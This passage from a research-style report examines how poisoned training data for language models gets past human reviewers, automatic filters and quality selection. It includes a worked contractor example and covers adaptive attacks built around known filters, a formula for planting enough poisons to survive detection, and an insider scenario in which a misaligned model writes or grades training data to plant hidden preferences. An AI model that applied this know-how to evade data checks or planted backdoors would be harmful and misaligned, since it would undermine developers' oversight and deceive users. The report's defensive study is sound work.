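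Even when individual flags are unreliable, a developer who knows where each example came from can learn something by comparing flag counts between suppliers. Suppose one contractor supplied 1,000 of the 50,000 examples, including all 250 poisons. The auditor would flag about 263 of that contractor's examples, compared with about 50 in every 1,000 from other suppliers. The developer couldn't tell which of the 263 were poisoned, but would have good reason to set aside all of the contractor's work. This depends on the auditor flagging a much larger share of poisons than of clean examples, which the Phantom Transfer judge did not do. An innocent supplier could also get a high count by writing about an unusual subject, so the fairest comparison is with other suppliers' examples on the same subject.

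## Human review of training examples

If an auditor flags an unusual share of one contractor's work, the developer will probably ask a person to read it. The contractor is relying on that reader to see only good advice about tomatoes. Published tests of whether readers notice poisoned text are small, and most used single sentences written for classifiers.

### Seven readers and 400 sentences

You and Lowd paid seven students, all native English speakers, to look for poisoned film reviews. Before the search, the students labeled the sentiment of 220 texts, then rated how closely rewritten reviews matched the originals in meaning and style. These tasks also taught them what poisoned text looks like.

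After a practice round with explained examples, the students read 200 poisoned and 200 clean sentences, in pages of 20. Each page had ten clean sentences and one poisoned sentence from each of ten attacks, in random order. They had to select the sentences that stood out and were likely to be poisoned.

You and Lowd's measure, the attack invisibility rate, is the share of poisons that readers miss:

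attack invisibility rate = poisons missed / all poisons = 1 − detection rate

Seven students each judged 20 poisons from each attack, for a total of 140 verdicts per attack. They missed the inserted sentence in 31 of 140 verdicts, or 22%. The table compares five older attacks with versions that use only one attribute of each attack's texts, as described in the section on style triggers.

| Older attack | Missed, full attack | Missed, one attribute | Attack success, full attack | Attack success, one attribute |
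|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence inserted | 22% | 72% | 95.7% | 72.0% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 38% | 64% | 80.6% | 99.8% |
| Biblical style | 36% | 45% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Tweet style | 54% | 64% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Plain paraphrase | 94% | 76% | 10.9% | 83.3% |

Readers missed 94% of the plain paraphrases, but that attack barely worked. The two narrow styles, short choppy sentences and internet slang, are the most worrying because readers missed them 64% of the time and both attacks succeeded more than 97% of the time.

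Llama 3 wrote both the plain paraphrases and the styled texts. Readers accepted nearly all of the paraphrases, so they were probably reacting to the styles rather than to signs of machine writing.

Readers missed the single-attribute versions of the biblical and tweet styles 9 or 10 points more often than the full styles. That difference could be chance, since each version had only 140 verdicts and these weren't independent, with seven for each sentence. You and Lowd report that single attributes raised the miss rate by an average of 15.6 points, but nearly all of that comes from the first two rows, because the increases in the biblical and tweet rows roughly cancel the decrease for plain paraphrases.

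### False alarms on clean sentences

A miss rate means little without a false positive rate, because a reader who flagged every sentence would miss nothing. You and Lowd measured how often readers correctly left clean sentences alone, but the paper shows the result only as a line on a chart, without a number. They use the line as a benchmark, since readers who accept poisoned text as often as clean text can't tell the two apart.

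Readers flagged only 6% of the plain paraphrases, which gives a rough idea of how often they flagged clean sentences. If the two rates were about the same, readers were six times as likely to flag a choppy poison (36%) as a clean sentence. However, many of the original reviews are odd fragments, which readers may have flagged more often than the smooth paraphrases. If they also flagged 36% of the clean sentences, their verdicts on the choppy poisons were no better than guesses.

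Even in the favorable case, a reader with a 36% detection rate and a 6% false positive rate would flag about 3,000 clean examples to catch 18 of the 50 poisons in a dataset of 50,000 examples.

### Is the label right, or does the text look odd?

The sentiment task shows that the results of human review depend heavily on what the reviewer has to check. A majority of the students agreed with the label on 93% of clean sentences, but on only 18% of those rewritten into an unusual structure. The rewriting often destroyed the meaning, as when a review that called a film a harmless diversion became "If it's routine, it's not there."

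A reviewer who only checked labels would therefore have rejected about 82% of these poisons, more than the 62% that readers found when looking for poison. The same check would not have helped against the single-attribute attacks. The students disagreed with the labels on 7% of the biblical poisons and none of the others, and they disagreed at least as often on clean sentences. Each of these figures comes from at most 20 texts.

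Earlier studies often had narrower aims. For example, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *KALLIMA*, wanted to show that the labels on their poisoned texts were still correct. For each type of trigger, five annotators labeled the sentiment of 60 poisoned texts. Their labels matched the assigned ones much more often for clean-label poisons than for poisons with deliberately changed labels. But the annotators didn't have to say whether anything looked wrong. One poison changed the praise "Campanella gets the tone just right" to "Campanona gets the hue just correct", which is still positive, but a reader looking for odd text would surely notice it.

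*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) reports a test in which three annotators read 40 poisoned and 160 clean texts and decided whether a person or a machine had written each one. The results are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the two answers. With this mix of texts, flipping a coin would score about 45%.

| Poison | Film reviews | Offensive language | News stories |
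|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word inserted | 81.2% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 65.3% | 68.1% | 74.4% |
| Synonyms substituted, no trigger | 56.7% | 50.9% | 68.3% |

The synonym attack was the hardest to recognize, though annotators did somewhat better than chance on film reviews and clearly better on news. Asking whether a person or a program wrote a text made sense when clean text came from people and poisons came from programs. It is much less useful for instruction data, because a language model may have written every response in the dataset.

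### Readers, similarity scores and clustering

Researchers often use automatic scores instead of human readers to compare each poisoned text with its original, and they treat high similarity as evidence that people wouldn't notice the change. In a study by You and Lowd, two such scores did not correlate strongly with readers' judgments.

Their figures for the ten attacks allow a more exact comparison. A correlation of 1 means that a score rises exactly linearly with the miss rate, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

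| Measure of similarity to the original | Correlation with the share of poisons missed |
|---|---|
| Readers' rating of grammar and style | 0.80 |
| ParaScore, an automatic paraphrase score | −0.12 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | −0.34 |

The readers' ratings predicted fairly well which poisons they would miss, while the automatic scores correlated slightly in the wrong direction. But ten attacks is a small sample, and the inserted-sentence attack strongly affects the result. Without it, ParaScore's correlation rises to about 0.5. ParaScore gave that attack the highest score of the ten because inserting a sentence leaves all the original words in place, but readers found it the easiest to spot.

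Human readers and automatic defenses can catch different attacks. CUBE, the clustering filter, hardly affected the inserted-sentence attack, which still succeeded 95.2% of the time, but readers caught 78% of its poisons. CUBE reduced the success rate of the full tweet-style attack to zero, while readers missed more than half of its poisons. A developer who used both would have a good chance of stopping either attack.

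The narrow styles are harder for both human readers and CUBE to catch. Readers missed 64% of the choppy sentences, and the attack still succeeded 32% of the time after CUBE had filtered the data.

### Topics and inserted sentences

A person who reads a question about tomatoes has no reason to suspect that the topic is a trigger. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used both topics and fixed sentences as triggers. The attacker alters LoRA weights that someone has shared online, then uploads the altered version. Two of the poisoned models responded to a fixed sentence. Another gave hostile answers about a politician, and a medical chatbot recommended a particular drug when a question involved basketball.

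ONION, the word-deletion filter, flagged 5.3% and 3.4% of the inputs with a fixed sentence and none of those with a topic trigger. A person might do better on the fixed sentences, since one is a command in capital letters. But a question about a basketball injury looks like any other patient's question, so a reviewer who saw only the inputs would have to guess which ones contained a trigger.

People could score below chance even if topics are not especially deceptive. If a triggered question is entirely ordinary, they will choose whichever of the other four looks strangest. A test like this also shows people only the input, so it doesn't measure whether they would notice the drug recommendation in the medical chatbot's answer.

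### The chance that a reviewer ever sees a poison

Few developers can have people read every example, so they check a sample. If a share *r* of the dataset is poisoned and a reviewer catches a share *d* of the poisons they read, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of *n* examples is about

1 − (1 − *rd*)ⁿ

Suppose 50 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, so *r* is 0.1%, and the reviewer reads 500. The sample contains at least one poisoned example about 39% of the time. If the reviewer misses 64% of the poisoned examples, *d* is 36%, and the chance of catching at least one falls to about 16%.

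The next table uses miss rates from You and Lowd's study. At two minutes per example, reading the three samples would take roughly 17, 67 and 167 hours.

| Examples read | Reviewer misses none | Misses 22% (inserted sentence) | Misses 64% (choppy sentences) | Misses 94% (plain paraphrase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 32% | 16% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 79% | 51% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 98% | 83% | 26% |

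These estimates are probably optimistic. You and Lowd's readers knew they were looking for poison, had practiced, and worked on pages where half the sentences were poisoned. An annotator checking routine data might see one poisoned example in a thousand and have instructions that mention only accuracy and tone.

Catching one poisoned example also leaves the other 49 in the dataset. A text search will find the rest if the reviewer notices "Fernley", but if the only thing wrong is a choppy style, the reviewer may just delete the example as awkward and move on.

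Choosing which examples to review can help more than reviewing faster. Suppose one contractor supplied 1,000 of the 50,000 examples, including all 50 poisons. A random sample of 100 from that contractor's work would contain five poisons on average. Even if the reviewer missed 64% of the poisons they read, the chance of catching at least one would be about 84%, compared with 16% for the earlier sample of 500 from the whole dataset. The developer would need a reason to single out that contractor, such as an unusual number of flags from an automatic auditor or no previous work to judge by.

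### More than one reader

A developer can also have several people read each example, but the result depends on how the developer combines their verdicts. Suppose seven reviewers each flag 36% of poisoned examples and 6% of clean ones, and their errors are independent.

| Flags needed to remove an example | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 7 | 96% | 35% |
| At least 2 of 7 | 78% | 6% |
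| At least 3 of 7 | 49% | 0.6% |
| At least 4 of 7 (a majority) | 22% | 0.04% |

A majority vote finds fewer poisons than a single reviewer, because most reviewers miss any given one. Removing every example that at least two reviewers flag catches more than twice as many poisons here as one reviewer does, and discards about as much clean data. The gain would be smaller in practice, because some poisons would look normal to everyone and several reviewers would flag some odd but innocent examples. This method also takes seven times as much reading as using one reviewer.

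Majority voting suits ordinary labeling, where most annotators get the answer right and the vote corrects occasional mistakes. When used to look for poison, it could discard a correct flag from the only reviewer who noticed the problem.

### Long answers, preference pairs and whole datasets

In the study by You and Lowd, students read single sentences. Neither this study nor the two older ones tested how well people find poisons in long responses, preference pairs or complete datasets. None of the three tested subject experts or reviewers working with an AI auditor.

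The miss rate for the contractor's answers could be higher or lower than 64%. It could be lower because a long answer gives a reviewer more to check and the payload is in plain view. An experienced gardener would know that a new watering can doesn't cure yellow leaves. But a recommendation can also be sensible, and a reviewer reading 200 words of sound advice might not question one brand name.

In a preference pair, the reviewer can compare two answers, which should make the brand name easier to notice. The comparison could also make the poison easier to approve if the reviewer is asked to decide which answer is better and the contractor has made the Fernley answer slightly better.

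You and Lowd's pages each contained only one poisoned example from each attack, which also hid the repetition that might reveal an attack. A reviewer who read all the contractor's tomato answers together might notice the repeated mentions of Fernley by the third or fourth answer. In the usual random order, the same reviewer could read hundreds of examples between mentions.

An AI auditor could sort the examples by subject or supplier and list the names that keep recurring. The gardening company's staff could then say whether anyone there had agreed to promote Fernley, which can't be determined from the text alone. However, staff who trust the auditor may read the unflagged examples less carefully.

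## Poisons designed against a known filter

Researchers tested most of the filters described so far on poisons not adjusted to evade them. A real attacker may know how the data is filtered. The Olmo developers published their filtering steps, and the contractor might hear from a colleague that the gardening company discards answers with high perplexity. He could then revise each poison until it passes.

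### The attacker's constrained problem

Without a filter, the attacker chooses a set of poisons *S* to maximize *R*(*θ*(*S*)), the success of the attack on the trained model. A filter adds a condition. Let *q*(*x*) be the filter's score for example *x*, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and let *τ* be the cutoff above which the developer discards an example. The problem becomes

choose *S* to maximize *R*(*θ*(*S*)), subject to *q*(*x*) ≤ *τ* for every *x* in *S*

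If the filter examines the whole dataset, *q* scores the clean and poisoned data together instead of one example at a time.

Let *V*(*τ*) be the best result the attacker can get at cutoff *τ*. A stricter cutoff leaves fewer poisons to choose from, so *V* falls or stays the same, provided the filter removes no clean data. The filter offers little protection against an attacker who knows about it if *V* hardly falls until the cutoff discards much of the clean data. If *V* drops to almost nothing while the developer loses only 1% of the clean data, the filter works even against an attacker who knows exactly how it operates.

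How fast *V* falls depends on whether the filter measures something the poison needs. The table applies this to the contractor's 50 tomato answers.

| The company discards answers that | What the contractor has to change | Loss to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Have high perplexity | Nothing, because his answers are already fluent | None |
| Get low quality grades | Give better advice around the recommendation | Little or none |
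| Name a brand that appears in more than 10 answers | Name Fernley in at most 10 answers | Large |
| Name any brand | Drop Fernley altogether | Total |

A recommendation doesn't need awkward language or bad advice, so the attacker gives up almost nothing to pass the first two filters. The last two measure the payload itself, but the strictest one would also delete every honest answer that names a product, which a gardening company might not accept.

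### Evading anomaly filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021, first released in 2018) studied the constrained problem for classifiers in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They tested five filters that remove anomalous training examples, using measures such as an example's distance from the center of its class, its distance from its nearest neighbors, and its training loss.

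With 3% poisoned data, attacks designed to evade known filters raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The same filters stopped older attacks that weren't designed to evade them, so a developer who tested only against the older attacks would have greatly overestimated how well the filters worked.

The new attacks kept each poison within the filters' limits and placed poisons near one another. A strange example on its own has no close neighbors, but a few similar poisons beside it make it look normal to a filter that checks for neighbors. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), such filters assume that poisons lie far from the clean data, and an attacker who knows this can evade them.

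The attacks had very little effect on a third classifier, which distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. The filters constrained the attacker in this case, probably because the two digits look so different that an image ordinary enough to pass as a 1 can't do much to confuse the classifier about 7s. The same kind of filter can therefore work well on one dataset and poorly on another.

A failed attack is weak evidence for a filter, since a cleverer attacker might have succeeded. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated approximate upper bounds on the error that a broad family of attacks could cause when a developer removes outliers and then trains. This amounts to a ceiling on *V*(*τ*), which is far more reassuring than a series of failed attacks. None of the studies of instruction data described so far offers a comparable guarantee.

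### Does hiding a poison weaken it?

The ten attacks that You and Lowd showed to human readers give only limited evidence that better-hidden poisons are weaker. The attacks that readers missed more often tended to succeed less often, with a correlation of about −0.68. But much of that correlation comes from the plain paraphrase, which was well hidden but weak, and without it the correlation is about −0.38.

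AutoPoison points the other way, because its model-written answers were both more fluent and more effective than answers with an inserted brand phrase.

There doesn't seem to be a general rule for how much strength a poison loses by being stealthier. Evading a particular filter may weaken a particular payload, and researchers have to measure that effect for each combination.

### Selecting data for quality

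Many developers score their data for quality and train only on the best of it. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether this selection also removes poisons meant to weaken a model's safeguards.

The researchers mixed 100 poisons with 1,900 ordinary examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. A scoring model called DataMan ranked all 2,000 examples by quality, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring share and trained a model on the rest. They then gave the trained model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4o-mini rated how harmful each answer was from 1 to 5.

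Some poisons were openly harmful, and others were harmless-looking examples that earlier methods had identified as likely to weaken safeguards. The table gives results for Llama2-7B-Chat, with one of the two harmless-looking sets. The model scored 1.13 before this training.

| Share of data discarded | Openly harmful poisons left, of 100 | Harm score | Harmless-looking poisons left, of 100 | Harm score | Harm score, clean data only |
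|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 4.42 | 100 | 2.51 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 30 | 3.92 | 98 | 2.28 | 2.33 |
| 30% | 6 | 2.50 | 83 | 2.36 | 2.28 |
| 50% | 6 | 2.29 | 83 | 2.37 | 2.08 |
| 70% | 6 | 2.33 | 83 | 1.86 | 2.18 |
| 90% | 0 | 1.87 | 39 | 2.05 | 1.65 |

Discarding the worst tenth of the data removed 70 of the 100 openly harmful poisons, along with about 130 clean examples (7% of the clean ones). That is a good result for a filter not designed to find poison, but the remaining 30 poisons still caused most of the damage. When only six were left, the score was close to that of clean data.

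The harmless-looking examples survived the quality filter more often than ordinary ones. Discarding half the data at random would have removed about 50 of them, but the filter removed only 17. Their share of the data therefore rose from 5% to about 8%, and it reached nearly 20% at the strictest setting. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem with another selector, Superfiltering, which removed good examples faster than openly harmful ones on one dataset.

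The evidence that the surviving examples made models less safe is weaker than the paper suggests. On their own, the 100 harmless-looking examples raised Llama2's harm score from 1.13 to 3.46, a large increase. When they were mixed with clean data, the score stayed within about 0.4 points of the score for clean data alone at every setting, and was sometimes lower. Clean data alone doubled the harm score, so most of the change in the mixed tests came from fine-tuning itself. The effect also varied by model. The same kind of examples on their own raised Qwen2-7B's score only from 1.69 to 1.84.

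The selector discarded 90% of the data but kept more than 90% of the harmful samples tuned to it. The three models trained on the remaining data scored between 3.30 and 4.01.

The openly harmful poisons were evidently often low quality, but training data can be harmful without being low quality. The quality filter therefore works well against careless attackers but badly against careful ones.

### An insider who knows the defenses

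*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who works inside the developer and knows its defenses, and so is better placed than the contractor. The attacker may be an employee or a misaligned model that writes data or grades answers. The developer knows what the training is for but not what the attacker wants. The study came out of LASR Labs, a research program on AI risk, and had not been peer-reviewed.

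The training also has to achieve its legitimate purpose, which here was shorter answers. The attacker secretly wanted to make Gemma-3-12B favor either turkeys or the United Kingdom. One attack, an early form of Phantom Transfer, used ordinary fine-tuning on short answers from a model with that preference.

The other attack used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and a grader rewards the good ones. The grader rewarded short answers but also gave extra points for praising the target, and the attacker added prompts that gave the model a chance to praise it.

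The table gives detection rates for three filters, with false positive rates in parentheses where the data contained clean examples. One filter used GPT-5-mini as a judge, and the other two compared words or meanings with a clean reference set.

| Attack | LLM judge | Word frequency | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, turkeys, all data poisoned | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, UK, all data poisoned | 10% | 6% | 7% |
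| Rewards, turkeys, 25% poisoned | 19% (0%) | 32% (1%) | 68% (1%) |
| Rewards, UK, 25% poisoned | 7% (3%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (0%) |

The reward attack needs prompts that let the model bring up the target. The filters measured something the attack needed for both targets, but it stood out only for turkeys, which appear in just 0.1% of ordinary Alpaca examples, compared with 2.2% for the United Kingdom. The fine-tuning attack needs no such prompts, and the filters found few of its poisons. For comparison, removing a random tenth of the data would have caught 10% of them.

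Retraining on the filtered data didn't noticeably weaken the fine-tuning attacks. The reward attacks became weaker after nearly every filter, but they weakened about as much in the control, which removed a random tenth of the data and left the share of poison almost unchanged. The researchers suspect that some of the apparent benefit was chance variation between training runs. The filters consistently beat random removal only against the turkey attacks.

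The study also tested a version of the UK attack that was meant to be stealthier, with prompts taken from Alpaca itself. Even with 50% poison instead of 25%, it was less effective after filtering than the version with custom prompts. The judge also flagged more of its poisons, 23% compared with 7%, though it flagged more clean examples too.

These results probably don't show the worst an insider could do. The attacker in the study may know the filters, but the researchers didn't adjust the poisons to the filters' scores.

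### What a partial filter achieves

If a filter catches 90% of 250 poisons, like the auditor in the earlier example, 25 remain. Whether 25 are enough for the attack to succeed depends on whether it needs a certain number of poisons or a certain share of the data.

The strongest evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model,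 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Tan and colleagues report a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for their "Sure" attack, which was largely the same for datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

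A filter that left 25 poisons would probably have stopped these attacks. Even 60% detection would have reduced the 250 planted documents to 100, the number that failed. But an attacker who knows the detection rate *d* can allow for it. To have *k* poisons survive on average, the attacker plants

*k* / (1 − *d*)

If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to submit 2,500 to get 250 through. Someone who posts text on the public web might manage this, but a contractor hired to write a few hundred examples couldn't.

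The thresholds also don't apply to every attack. Virtual Prompt Injection had a clear effect with only 26 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues used a distinctive trigger with an obvious payload, and they acknowledge that more complex behaviors may need different amounts of data.

Phantom Transfer, by contrast, depended on the poison's share of the dataset. If a filter catches a share *d* of the poisons and wrongly removes a share *f* of the clean data, the poison rate changes from *r* to

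*r*(1 − *d*) / [*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)]

If a dataset of 50,000 examples contains 250 poisons, a filter that catches 90% of the poisons and wrongly removes 5% of the clean examples lowers the poisoning rate from 0.5% to about 0.05%. If the filter removes the same share of clean and poisoned examples, the rate doesn't change.

Discarding data at random gives some protection against an attack that depends on the number of poisoned examples, though it requires discarding a lot of data, but it gives none against an attack that depends on their share. The quality-selection results don't show whether number or share matters more for openly harmful poisons, because discarding the worst 30% of the data cut both their number, from 100 to 6, and their share, from 5% to about 0.4%.

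The poisons that pass the filter also aren't a random sample, since they are the ones it scored as least suspicious. If the filter measures something the payload depends on, they may be the weakest poisons. Otherwise they can be as strong as the rest.

### Combining two filters

Two partial filters can protect better than one, depending on whether they miss the same poisons. Suppose one catches 60% and the other 70%, and the developer discards anything that either flags. If their misses are independent, the share left is

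(1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.12

If the stronger filter catches every poison that the weaker one catches, adding the weaker filter removes no more poisons, and 30% remain. Of 250 poisons, 75 would then survive instead of 30. An attack that needs about 50 would work with 75 survivors but not with 30.

False positives also accumulate. Two filters that each discard 5% of the clean data will together discard about 9.75% if their errors are independent.

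Filters that measure similar things, such as perplexity and ONION, tend to miss the same poisons. The poisons that human readers miss overlap much less with those that the clustering filter CUBE misses.

An attacker who knows both filters can also look for poisons that pass both, even though the filters may make independent errors on a standard set of poisons. Koh and colleagues designed attacks this way against several anomaly filters at once. The 12% figure is therefore reliable only for attackers who haven't prepared for the combination. A second filter is most useful when it forces the attacker to give up something the first one allowed, as a limit on brand mentions would after a perplexity check.

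### Testing a filter fairly

A fair test of a filter needs an adaptive attack, meaning one redesigned to get past that particular filter. Koh and colleagues argue that developers should test defenses this way, and their results show how misleading tests with older attacks can be. The testers should know how the filter works, have time to try several approaches, and report the most successful one. Even then, the test can underestimate what a better attacker could do.

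Evaluators also need to fix the false positive rate before comparing detection rates, because any filter can catch more poison by discarding more data overall. They need to choose the clean data for this step carefully. *Insider Training* calibrated its filters on Dolly and then ran them on an unpoisoned set of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach refusals.

| Intended false positive rate | Actual rate, meaning filter | Actual rate, word-frequency filter |
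|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 77.6% |

A developer who trusted the intended rate of 10% could have lost more than three-quarters of a useful dataset. The calibration data should cover the same subjects and purposes as the data the filter will screen. Testers should then measure the rate again on clean examples they didn't use to set the cutoff.

Finally, they should retrain on the data the filter leaves and measure the attack again. The result means little without three comparisons. A model trained on the unfiltered data shows how strong the attack was before filtering. A model trained after removing the same number of examples at random shows whether the filter's choices mattered, and one trained on clean data shows how much of the remaining bad behavior came from the poison. Each comparison needs several training runs, since results can differ by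 chance.

For instruction data, the study by Li and colleagues comes fairly close to this standard. They included poisons tuned to the selector, retrained three models after filtering and compared them with models trained on clean data. But they fixed the share of all data discarded instead of the false positive rate, so the loss of clean data varied with the attack. They also compared harm after filtering only with harm after clean and unfiltered training, so their results don't show how much removing data at random would have reduced it.
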